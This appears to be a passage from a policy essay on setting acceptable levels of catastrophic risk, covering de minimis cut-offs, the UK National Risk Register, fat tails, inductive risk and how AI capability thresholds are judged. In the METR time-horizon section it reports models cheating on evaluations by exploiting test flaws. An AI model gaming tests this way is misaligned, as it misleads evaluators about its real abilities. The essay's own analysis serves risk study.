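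Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to rescue the principle by ignoring events that are abnormal rather than improbable. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A particular ticket winning the lottery is very improbable but needs no special explanation, while a sound bridge collapsing in calm weather does. This avoids the splitting problem in some cases, because dividing an event into smaller ones makes each one less probable but not more abnormal. But the test can still rate the two paints as equal if the illness counts as abnormal, and nobody yet knows what is normal for a new technology.

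Even without a cut-off, a method can hide rare catastrophes if its lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. If that band is "less than 1 in 500", a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance gets the same score as one with a chance of one in a billion. Adjusting the acceptable level cannot separate them, as with a severity category that has no upper limit. The assessor has to write down the probability, or at least add more bands.

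### The worst case that counts as reasonable

The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment, excludes very unlikely scenarios without stating a numerical cutoff. It rates a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each emergency, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes as the worst plausible form of the risk once assessors have set aside highly unlikely variations. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report, describes this scenario as a subjective judgment that falls somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

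The register's entries on new diseases show how much can depend on that judgment. The 2017 edition gave pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. Its estimate for influenza was that up to half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. For emerging diseases, a category that included new coronaviruses, the estimate was several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with COVID-19 as a cause, and the figure given in a House of Lords (2023) debate on the committee's report was about 211,000.

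So the register failed because it was based on too mild a version of a new disease, not because it gave such a disease a low probability. The table gives invented figures for three versions of an outbreak.

| Version | Chance over five years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Large | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Extreme | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |

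If the assessor picks the small version, the register shows a common and fairly minor problem that accounts for less than 1% of the expected deaths in the table. If the assessor picks the large version, the register still leaves out the extreme version as highly unlikely, although it contributes as many expected deaths as the large one. An official who sees only one row cannot account for the others by setting a stricter limit.

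According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), each scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" so that officials do not compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The register is also a planning tool, and hospitals can't keep enough beds for every imaginable disease. But a scenario suited to planning can understate the risk. Sam Hilton told the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the government based its worst case for influenza on what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, and not only on how bad a pandemic could be. Under that approach, the more a disaster would exceed the country's ability to respond, the more likely assessors are to replace it with a smaller one.

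Other parts of the method also made extreme risks look smaller. Assessors scored each scenario's impact on several dimensions, such as human welfare, economic damage and international relations, and averaged the scores. With seven dimensions, an event that scored five for loss of life and one for everything else would average about 1.6. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, told the committee that this average was not meaningful.

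The internal assessment also looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of it, defended the short window, saying that forecasts become less certain over longer periods. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser at the time, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The window hardly matters for a steady risk, because officials can convert the limit to a different period. But suppose one risk stays at 0.15% a year, while another, from a new technology, starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. Over two years both come to 0.3%, so no limit on the two-year figure can separate them. Over five years the steady risk comes to about 0.75% and the growing one to about 3%.

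The committee concluded that the timescale and impact scores did not suit very unlikely or slow-moving disasters, and that the matrix might give officials false confidence. It asked for a five-year window, a separate 15-year assessment for the least likely and most serious risks, and several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms.

The UK government accepted many of the committee's recommendations and promised to consider others. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a five-year window, and that year officials began updating the register whenever new evidence arrived, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that the pandemic scenario now covers unknown pathogens, or "disease X". Officials give the scenario the top impact score and a 5–25% likelihood, and they assume that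 up to half the population could develop symptoms. In the new entry for a digital outage, likelihoods range from 1% to over 25% and impacts from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. This range is closer to what the committee wanted than a single scenario.

In 2015, assessors excluded "highly implausible" scenarios before choosing a worst case. Ten years later, under the health assessment, they still had to discount "extreme or implausible variations". Officials have corrected the entry for new diseases because a pandemic revealed what they had missed, but they would have to find the next such mistake without a disaster to reveal it.

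### When the analysis itself may be wrong

All these exclusions depend on an estimate that a scenario is very unlikely, and the estimate may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a probability, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical slip. The overall probability therefore has two parts:

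(chance the analysis is sound × chance of the event if it is sound) + (chance the analysis is flawed × chance of the event if it is flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of error then contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, so the total chance is also about one in a million. Recalculating the reported figure as one in a trillion would barely change the total.

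The same doubt hardly affects larger probabilities. If the analysis had reported 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a flaw would leave the total at 1 in 1,000. The correction matters most for risks with very small probabilities, which are the ones a cut-off removes.

Ord and his co-authors tested the idea on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Suppose the argument for that figure has a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a billion. The total chance of disaster is then one in a billion billion, or ten thousand billion billion times the stated figure. That may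 be low enough to ignore, but Mangano's figure is no longer the reason to ignore it.

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons. The test released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would add very little to the explosion.

The weak point of the calculation is the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, which someone has to choose, usually with little evidence. A flaw in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the first example falls to about two in a billion. A person who wants to stop an experiment can get a worrying total by choosing a high figure. A second argument for safety can help more than debating the figure. If two arguments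 are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

A regulator cannot get the same result by applying a stricter limit to the reported figures. Suppose a new technology has a reported risk of one in a billion and the doubts described above. An old one has a reported risk of one in ten million, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that its analysis is flawed. If a flaw again implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is about 1.1 in ten million for the old technology and about ten in ten million for the new one. The new technology is therefore about nine times more dangerous once the assessor allows for error, even though its reported risk is 100 times lower.

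### Fat tails

For disasters with no obvious maximum size, it matters how quickly the probability falls as they get worse. Suppose an event that kills 100 people has a 1 in 100 chance each year, which is one expected death a year. If an event ten times as large is always 100 times rarer, events of 1,000 deaths add 0.1, events of 10,000 add 0.01, and the total stays close to 1.1 however large the events get. Ignoring events with less than a one in a million chance each year removes about a thousandth of that total.

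If an event ten times as large is only five times rarer, each step up in size adds twice as many expected deaths as the one before. Events that kill a billion people add 128 expected deaths, out of a total of 255 for all events up to that size. The same cut-off now removes the events that kill 100 million or a billion people, which account for three-quarters of the expected deaths. Statisticians worry about distributions like this second example, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, and call them fat-tailed.

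In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that very unlikely catastrophes can make the expected loss infinite. Scientists estimate future warming from limited data, so they are unsure of both the most likely figure and how far the truth might lie from it. The second uncertainty gives the probability distribution for warming a fat tail. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that each further loss hurts more as people become poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, his result, which he called the "dismal theorem", means that people should give up almost everything they have today to remove even a small chance of the worst outcomes.

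Weitzman did not recommend that. He concluded that an analyst who gets a moderate answer has usually capped the damage somewhere, and that the answer may depend mostly on where the cap is set. A threshold for acceptable expected loss doesn't help here, because an infinite expected loss exceeds every threshold and a finite one may reflect only the analyst's choice of cap.

William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the loss from extreme poverty or extinction is unlimited. People do not behave as if that loss were unlimited, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. Robert Pindyck (2011) argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that once the possible loss is finite, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. He also noted that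 several other catastrophes compete for the same money. These replies avoid an infinite expected loss, but Weitzman's practical point still holds. Someone has to decide how bad the end of civilisation would be, and for a fat-tailed risk that decision can affect the result more than the rest of the analysis.

### Is an AI catastrophe unlikely?

The argument over tiny probabilities applies to AI only if an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The MIT-led survey mentioned earlier, which counts more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, also suggests that experts don't consider the probability tiny.

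*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Participants rated only those of the 24 risk categories they said they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

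Without new safeguards, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. With safeguards, it was still above 10% in five categories and at least 5% in all 24. The table lists four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
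| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Adding these figures up would be a mistake, because one disaster could belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they chose 10% only as a convenient reference level.

The main objection to the figures is that the survey asked experts for the probability of an outcome but not for the steps that would lead to it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. One expert on cyberattacks might have pictured a collapse of the power grid, and another many thefts that together cost $100 billion. During a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage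 a year. The change left no level for losses between those two figures, so an expert who expected $50 billion had to round up to catastrophic or down to severe.

The averages may also hide disagreement. If eight experts in ten say 2% and the other two say 90%, the average is almost 20%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. The panel may also have been more worried than other specialists, because people could nominate themselves and only 20% of the 826 who received a tracked invitation completed the survey. In forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

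These are good reasons not to treat 21% as a measurement, but they do not make AI the kind of risk that a cut-off is meant for. The tournaments' lowest figure for a much larger disaster is 0.01%, and even that, spread over ten years, is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times a cut-off of one in a million. The risk can still be above the cut-off even if a survey figure is probably wrong. Someone who thinks that a figure of 10% has only a 1 in 20 chance of being about right, and that the risk is otherwise close to zero, should still put it at about 0.5% over five years.

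A probability of 10% over five years is about 2% a year. That is roughly 100 times the frequency at which HSE considers an accident with 50 deaths intolerable at a single industrial site. The comparison is rough, because HSE did not write its criterion for whole technologies and a loss of $100 billion might not kill anyone. But the gap is large enough that the risk would still need attention even if the survey's estimate were far too high.

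An AI catastrophe can still be left out of an assessment that looks at one scenario at a time. The 2026 UK register added attacks on data centres and water systems, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these additions to the rapid spread of AI. The reasonable worst case for each is up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The survey's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The register covers one country, while the survey covers the whole world. Officials also had to choose a single reasonable version of each attack, whereas the experts could give some weight to the extreme ones.

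Splitting a risk into separate pathways can also remove it from an assessment. If a 2% yearly risk comes from 30 equally likely pathways, each has a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,500 and requires its own chain of unusual events. Some company frameworks require assessors to find a pathway "plausible" before including it. An assessor following that rule could reject all 30 for understandable reasons and report that no risk remains.

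## How much evidence does it take to say that a threshold has been crossed?

An assessor who rejects a pathway as implausible has decided how much evidence to require before taking a danger seriously. A company makes the same decision when it says whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because tests rarely settle the question. The more evidence of danger it requires, the more likely it is to release a dangerous model and the less likely it is to hold back a safe one. Philosophers call the chance of either mistake inductive risk.

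### Drugs and belt buckles

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject one. He argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A laboratory checking a drug for a lethal amount of poison needs to be much surer of its answer than a factory checking belt buckles for defects.

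Rudner argued that value judgments are part of the scientific method itself. Philosophers already agreed that values influence which problems scientists study, but many held that those choices come before the science begins. Rudner's argument applies to statisticians, for example, who must choose a significance level before testing a hypothesis. At the usual 5% level, a test will report an effect in about one in 20 cases where none exists, and the data can't determine whether that error rate is acceptable. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

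*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) brought the argument to new readers. Douglas pointed out that scientists can make harmful mistakes long before they accept or reject a hypothesis, when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret the results. Officials who read only the final report never see most of these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences themselves.

### Three readings of the same rat livers

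Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats one of three daily doses for two years, with 50 female rats at each dose, and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the female rats' liver results when they set limits on dioxin.

Pathologists have evaluated those liver slides at least three times. Dow's team did so for the original study, Robert Squire for the EPA in 1980, and seven pathologists at the paper industry's request in 1990. The tumour counts differed each time, although the slides were the same. By 1990 a new classification system was supposed to make such judgments clearer, but the seven still disagreed. They voted, and their report described agreement among four of them as a "consensus". Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this evaluation.

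The way a pathologist classifies borderline slides can change a study's result. Suppose 4 of 50 undosed rats have clear tumours, and that among 50 dosed rats, 8 have clear tumours and another 8 have growths that might be tumours. A pathologist who counts only the clear cases finds tumours in 16% of the dosed rats and 8% of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Counting the borderline growths too raises the rate in dosed rats to 32%, which triples the chemical's estimated effect from 8 to 24 percentage points and makes the difference significant. Counting only clear cases risks exposing the public to a carcinogen, but including every borderline case could impose unnecessary costs on industry.

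Hiding from pathologists which rats received the chemical would largely cancel out any bias if borderline cases were equally common in both groups. But Douglas notes that most of the borderline cases were in rats given the two higher doses of dioxin, which visibly damaged the liver, so an experienced pathologist could recognise those slides. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but she cites a cost of about $3 million for a cancer study of just 200 rats.

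In Douglas's account, scientists may use values only to help decide how much evidence is enough. Values are never evidence for a claim, so scientists may not believe something just because they would like it to be true.

A pathologist's caution affects some chemicals' results more than others, because some chemicals produce more borderline cases. A regulator therefore can't correct for it by adjusting every result by the same factor. Suppose a second chemical gives 12 of 50 rats clear tumours and produces no borderline cases. It looks more dangerous than the chemical above if pathologists count only clear tumours, and less dangerous if they count borderline cases too. The regulator can't reverse either ranking by changing the limit on the tumour rate.

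### A rule for setting the bar

Decision theory offers a way to calculate how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A company that treats the model as dangerous makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it treats the model as safe, its expected cost is p × M. Caution is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

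p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Treat the model as dangerous when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-nineteenth as bad | 95% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| A million times as bad | About 1 in a million |

The top row describes a company that acts only once it is 95% sure of the danger. Its policy makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, which few people would say about a catastrophe. The company in the bottom row acts once the chance of danger reaches one in a million. It could hardly release anything, because the chance that the tests themselves were flawed will nearly always be greater than that.

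Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) derives a more general formula, which reduces to this one if F and M are differences in value between outcomes. F is how much better it is to release a safe model than to hold it back, so it includes all the good the model would have done. M is how much better it is to hold back a dangerous model than to release it.

*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (F. MacGillivray, 2019) complains that philosophers tend to describe overregulation as a burden on industry alone, although unnecessary precautions also use up money that could have protected people in other ways. An AI company that delays a model might likewise count only its lost sales and overlook the patients or network defenders the model would have helped. If the total harm from a delay is ten times the harm from lost sales alone, a company that would delay at a 1% probability that the threshold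 has been crossed should instead require about 9%.

The rule does not give values for F and M, and it assumes that average harm is the right thing to minimise. But it shows that a standard of evidence implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Can assessors leave the judgment to others?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor might use to inoculate children and a vet might use on pet monkeys. Suppose using a contaminated batch is 10,000 times as bad as discarding a clean one for the doctor, and 50 times as bad for the vet. The doctor should then reject the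 batch if the chance of live virus is above about 0.01%, and the vet if it is above about 2%. If the chance is 0.1%, the doctor should reject the batch and the vet should use it, so a scientist who declared it "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 0.1%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1%, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account does not resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities.

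In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), Gregor Betz proposed a different way to avoid this value judgment, which is to hedge a claim until it is safe to assert. Assessors who can't defend "the risk is 2%" may be able to defend "the risk is probably between 0.5% and 10%", or "we cannot exclude a risk of 10%". Betz was partly trying to protect people's freedom to decide by their own values, which they lose if scientists have built moral assumptions into the findings.

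An assessor who hedges completely, by saying that the risk is between 0% and 100%, cannot be wrong, but nobody can use that estimate. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to be wrong. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2020), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, see this trade-off between informing people and avoiding error as the core of the argument from inductive risk. How far to hedge therefore depends on how bad it would be to be wrong and how bad it would be to leave people uninformed.

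MacGillivray defends value-neutral risk assessment on other grounds. He says the debate rests on a poor picture of what risk assessors do, because they seldom test whether a substance is safe and mostly estimate how large a risk is. A clause in American law treats any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals as unsafe. He says this approach became hard to sustain as chemists detected more and more carcinogens in food, of very different strengths, and that regulators now rely less on absolute rules and more often compare levels of risk with the costs and benefits of acting on them.

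MacGillivray also argues that an assessor can't know how much harm a mistake would do without knowing which action will follow. Overestimating the risk of a flood does far more harm if the government moves a whole town than if it improves its evacuation plan. He would have assessors try several models, vary their assumptions and report how much the answer changes. A separate decision analysis would then bring in values openly, for example by putting a weight on each outcome.

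In their published reply, Hicks and colleagues grant that MacGillivray's criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but say they don't work against the broad one. Assessors who use several models still have to decide which models to use, how many, and which data are reliable enough to include. They can use a formal method to find out how much one of these choices matters, but not to make all of them. MacGillivray himself says that assessors can rarely describe every source of uncertainty formally. He also concedes that when an agency prescribes methods in advance, as the EPA did with its default options, the duty to consider the consequences of error moves from the assessor to the agency.

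So the replies can greatly reduce the number of value judgments that only the assessor can see or change, though some value judgments remain in the assessment. If the assessor reports a probability of 3% and explains how it shifts under other assumptions, an official can apply a bar of 1% or 10%, but if the assessor reports only that something is "safe", the official has to accept the assessor's bar.

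### When the answer has to be yes or no

Capability thresholds are less flexible than the graded estimates that MacGillivray describes, because a model either has the specified ability or it doesn't. In this respect they are more like the rule on carcinogenic additives.

The people who run the tests can still follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting a 3% probability that the model has the ability and leaving the verdict to someone else. But whoever turns 3% into a yes or a no must decide how high a probability is enough for a yes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by looking at the format in which they have to report their results. If the format allows only yes or no, an adviser who believes the probability is 3% must choose one, and the choice can't be neutral between wrongly saying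 yes and wrongly saying no.

Betz's approach does worse here. "We cannot exclude that the model has this ability" may be safe to assert, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed unless there is a rule for which way doubt counts. MacGillivray's proposal remains useful as advice on how to organise the work. A company can't avoid using weights in its decision, but it can publish them and keep its estimates separate from the decision.

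### A trial with 153 novices

The evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology shows how much the choice of a standard of evidence can matter. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the others with only the internet. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the whole workflow. 5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

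These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a very large effect. A standard calculation of the ratio between the two rates gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

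After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that pooled the individual tasks. From it, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data, but it deserves less trust than a test chosen beforehand, because researchers who analyze results in several ways are more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance.

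Suppose a company decides that AI help is dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical task. If the interval is a 95% probability range and the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled the chance of success.

| Rule | Verdict on the mid-2025 models |
|---|---|
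| Act only if the trial shows a significant effect | Not dangerous |
| Act if doubling is more likely than not | Not dangerous |
| Act if the chance of doubling exceeds 10% | Dangerous |
| Act if the chance of doubling exceeds 1% | Dangerous |

The trial found "no significant difference", but that is not evidence that AI does not help. The 13% figure does not show that AI is dangerous either, and it would change with a different model of the same data. Newer AI systems are also more capable than those in the trial, so neither result is much direct evidence about them.

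### How long a task can a cheating model complete?

Sometimes the doubt is about what to count as a success. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. It called none of these figures robust.

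Attempts in which a model cheats pose the same problem as the borderline liver slides. If a model exploits a flaw in the test, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have completed the task legitimately. Scoring the attempt as a failure raises the chance of missing a real ability, while scoring it as a success raises the chance of a false alarm, because it credits the model with an ability it never demonstrated. How bad each error would be therefore matters here too.

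If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it on the lowest figure and above it on the other two. Choosing a different number of hours would not fix this. An imaginary model that never cheats and has a horizon of 50 hours would score 50 under every scoring rule. It would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol on the lowest figure and below it on the other two, so no threshold could put the imaginary model above the line and GPT-5.6 Sol below it under all three rules.

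METR called none of its figures robust, so a company can say that no reliable measurement either demonstrates a long time horizon or rules one out. Whether the threshold counts as crossed therefore depends on which of these the company requires.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

These two standards place the burden of proof on different people. Under "has been shown", a model counts as safe until someone demonstrates the dangerous ability, whereas "cannot rule out" treats it as dangerous until someone demonstrates that the ability is missing.

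OpenAI used the more cautious wording for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. It also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. Reuters reported both in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, as it describes in *Path to Astra*. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a more restricted version two days later.

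Different measures can reasonably require different standards of evidence. A short pause causes smaller losses than months of restrictions on a finished product, so F is smaller and less evidence is needed. If a miss would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a pause that loses 10 makes sense when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above about 1%, while restrictions that lose 200 make sense only above about 17%. A company that waited for the stronger evidence before doing anything would forgo precautions that cause only small losses.

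Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of June 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true, since a model can speed up an expert team's work without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But "not crossed" could mean a 1% chance that the model has that ability or a 40% chance. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, only a chance of 1% or less would justify treating the model as below the threshold.

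OpenAI's "cannot rule out" and Anthropic's "not crossed" don't show which company's model was closer to its limit, because the two verdicts concern different dangers and depend on how much proof each company required.

### What 300 failures can rule out

Testing cannot completely rule out an ability. Suppose evaluators ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, the result still allows a success rate of up to about 1%. That could be serious, because an attacker who can try 100 times at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

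| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The figures assume that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are really ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and a model that fails a task once tends to fail it every time, the evidence is little stronger than 30 independent trials would provide, and it is consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%. The calculation also doesn't account for an attacker who finds a better way to prompt the model than the evaluators did.

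A 95% confidence level is itself a standard of evidence that someone has to choose, and it is not the probability that a model is dangerous. To calculate that probability, evaluators need to assume how likely each possible success rate was before the tests. If they treat all rates as equally likely, 300 failures in a row leave about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1%. A company that accepts at most a 1% chance of this would still have to treat the model as dangerous until it had seen about 460 failures in a row. Evaluators who already had good reasons to think the model incapable would need fewer. "Cannot rule out" has a definite meaning only once someone has stated the success rate that matters, how sure the company must be, and what it assumes before testing.

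### Could a stricter threshold make up for a weak burden of proof?

An official who thinks that "has been shown" is too lenient could keep that standard and lower the capability threshold. This works if the tests are equally precise for every model. Suppose each model's true time horizon could be anywhere from half to double its estimate. A model with an estimate of 20 hours is shown to exceed 10, and evaluators can't rule out that it reaches 40. So "shown to exceed 10 hours" and "cannot rule out 40 hours" cover the same models. The safety margin that the EU's code of practice asks developers to include shifts a threshold in much the same way.

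In practice, evaluators test some models much more than others. Suppose they have tested one model thoroughly and put its time horizon between 18 and 22 hours, but have barely tested another, whose time horizon could be anywhere between 5 and 45 hours. The well-tested model looks more dangerous if we compare what has been shown (the lower end of each range), but less dangerous if we compare what can't be ruled out (the upper end). With a limit of 30 hours, a "cannot rule out" rule stops only the barely tested model. A "has been shown" rule can't do that with any limit, because a limit low enough to stop the barely tested model would also stop the well-tested one.

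Under "has been shown", a company can also help a model pass by testing it less. "Cannot rule out" gives the company a reason to test more, although it could still run many trials with poor prompts and collect misleading failures. An official who sees the full ranges can apply either standard. If the company reports only that neither model "has been shown" to cross a 25-hour threshold, the official can't tell that one of them might have a horizon of 45 hours.

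## What do the methods written for AI already settle?

Before a limit on catastrophic risk can rule anything out, someone has to decide which harms count, which baseline to use, how to combine risks and how much proof to require. Three kinds of document now settle some of these questions for AI: a draft standard from European standards bodies on managing the risks of AI systems, the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and frameworks written by the companies that develop those models. Neither European document states a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the company frameworks rarely do.

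| Document | What the method fixes | What it leaves open | Who fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft European standard | Whose harm counts; risk as probability and severity | The acceptable level | The provider |
| EU code of practice | Tiers of model capability; a safety margin | Where the tiers lie; the size of the margin; the form of the estimates | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
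| Company frameworks | Which risks get in; which abilities trigger safeguards | Usually, how much risk may remain | The same company |

### A standard with no level in it

*AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft standard, prEN 18228, from CEN and CENELEC, which write standards for most of Europe. It supports the EU's AI Act and is mainly for providers, the companies and other bodies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. Providers must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its approach comes from product safety, so it is better suited to products such as software that sorts emergency calls than to the risk of an engineered pandemic.

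The draft settles whose harm counts. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only when that damage can affect one of those. A failure that destroyed $2 billion of goods without endangering anyone would exceed the monetary threshold in California's SB 53, but might not count as a risk under the draft. The draft also excludes risks to the organisation itself, such as lawsuits, which ISO 31000's broader definition of risk would include.

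The scope of an assessment covers a system's intended purpose and any misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. Providers define the intended purpose themselves, in their instructions and sales material. This works well for emergency-call software, which has few uses, but is harder for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues argue that assessors of such models have to look beyond intended uses, but they find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. If nobody foresees a misuse, the assessment gives it no probability or severity, so it can't make the system fail any criterion the provider chooses.

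An objective criterion can still depend on a value judgment. Suppose a provider decides that its software may miss no more than one emergency in 1,000 calls. That criterion is objective in the sense that two inspectors with the same data would reach the same verdict. But no data can show that the limit should be one rather than five, because the choice depends on how much the provider will spend, or how many false alarms ambulance crews should put up with, to avoid a missed heart attack.

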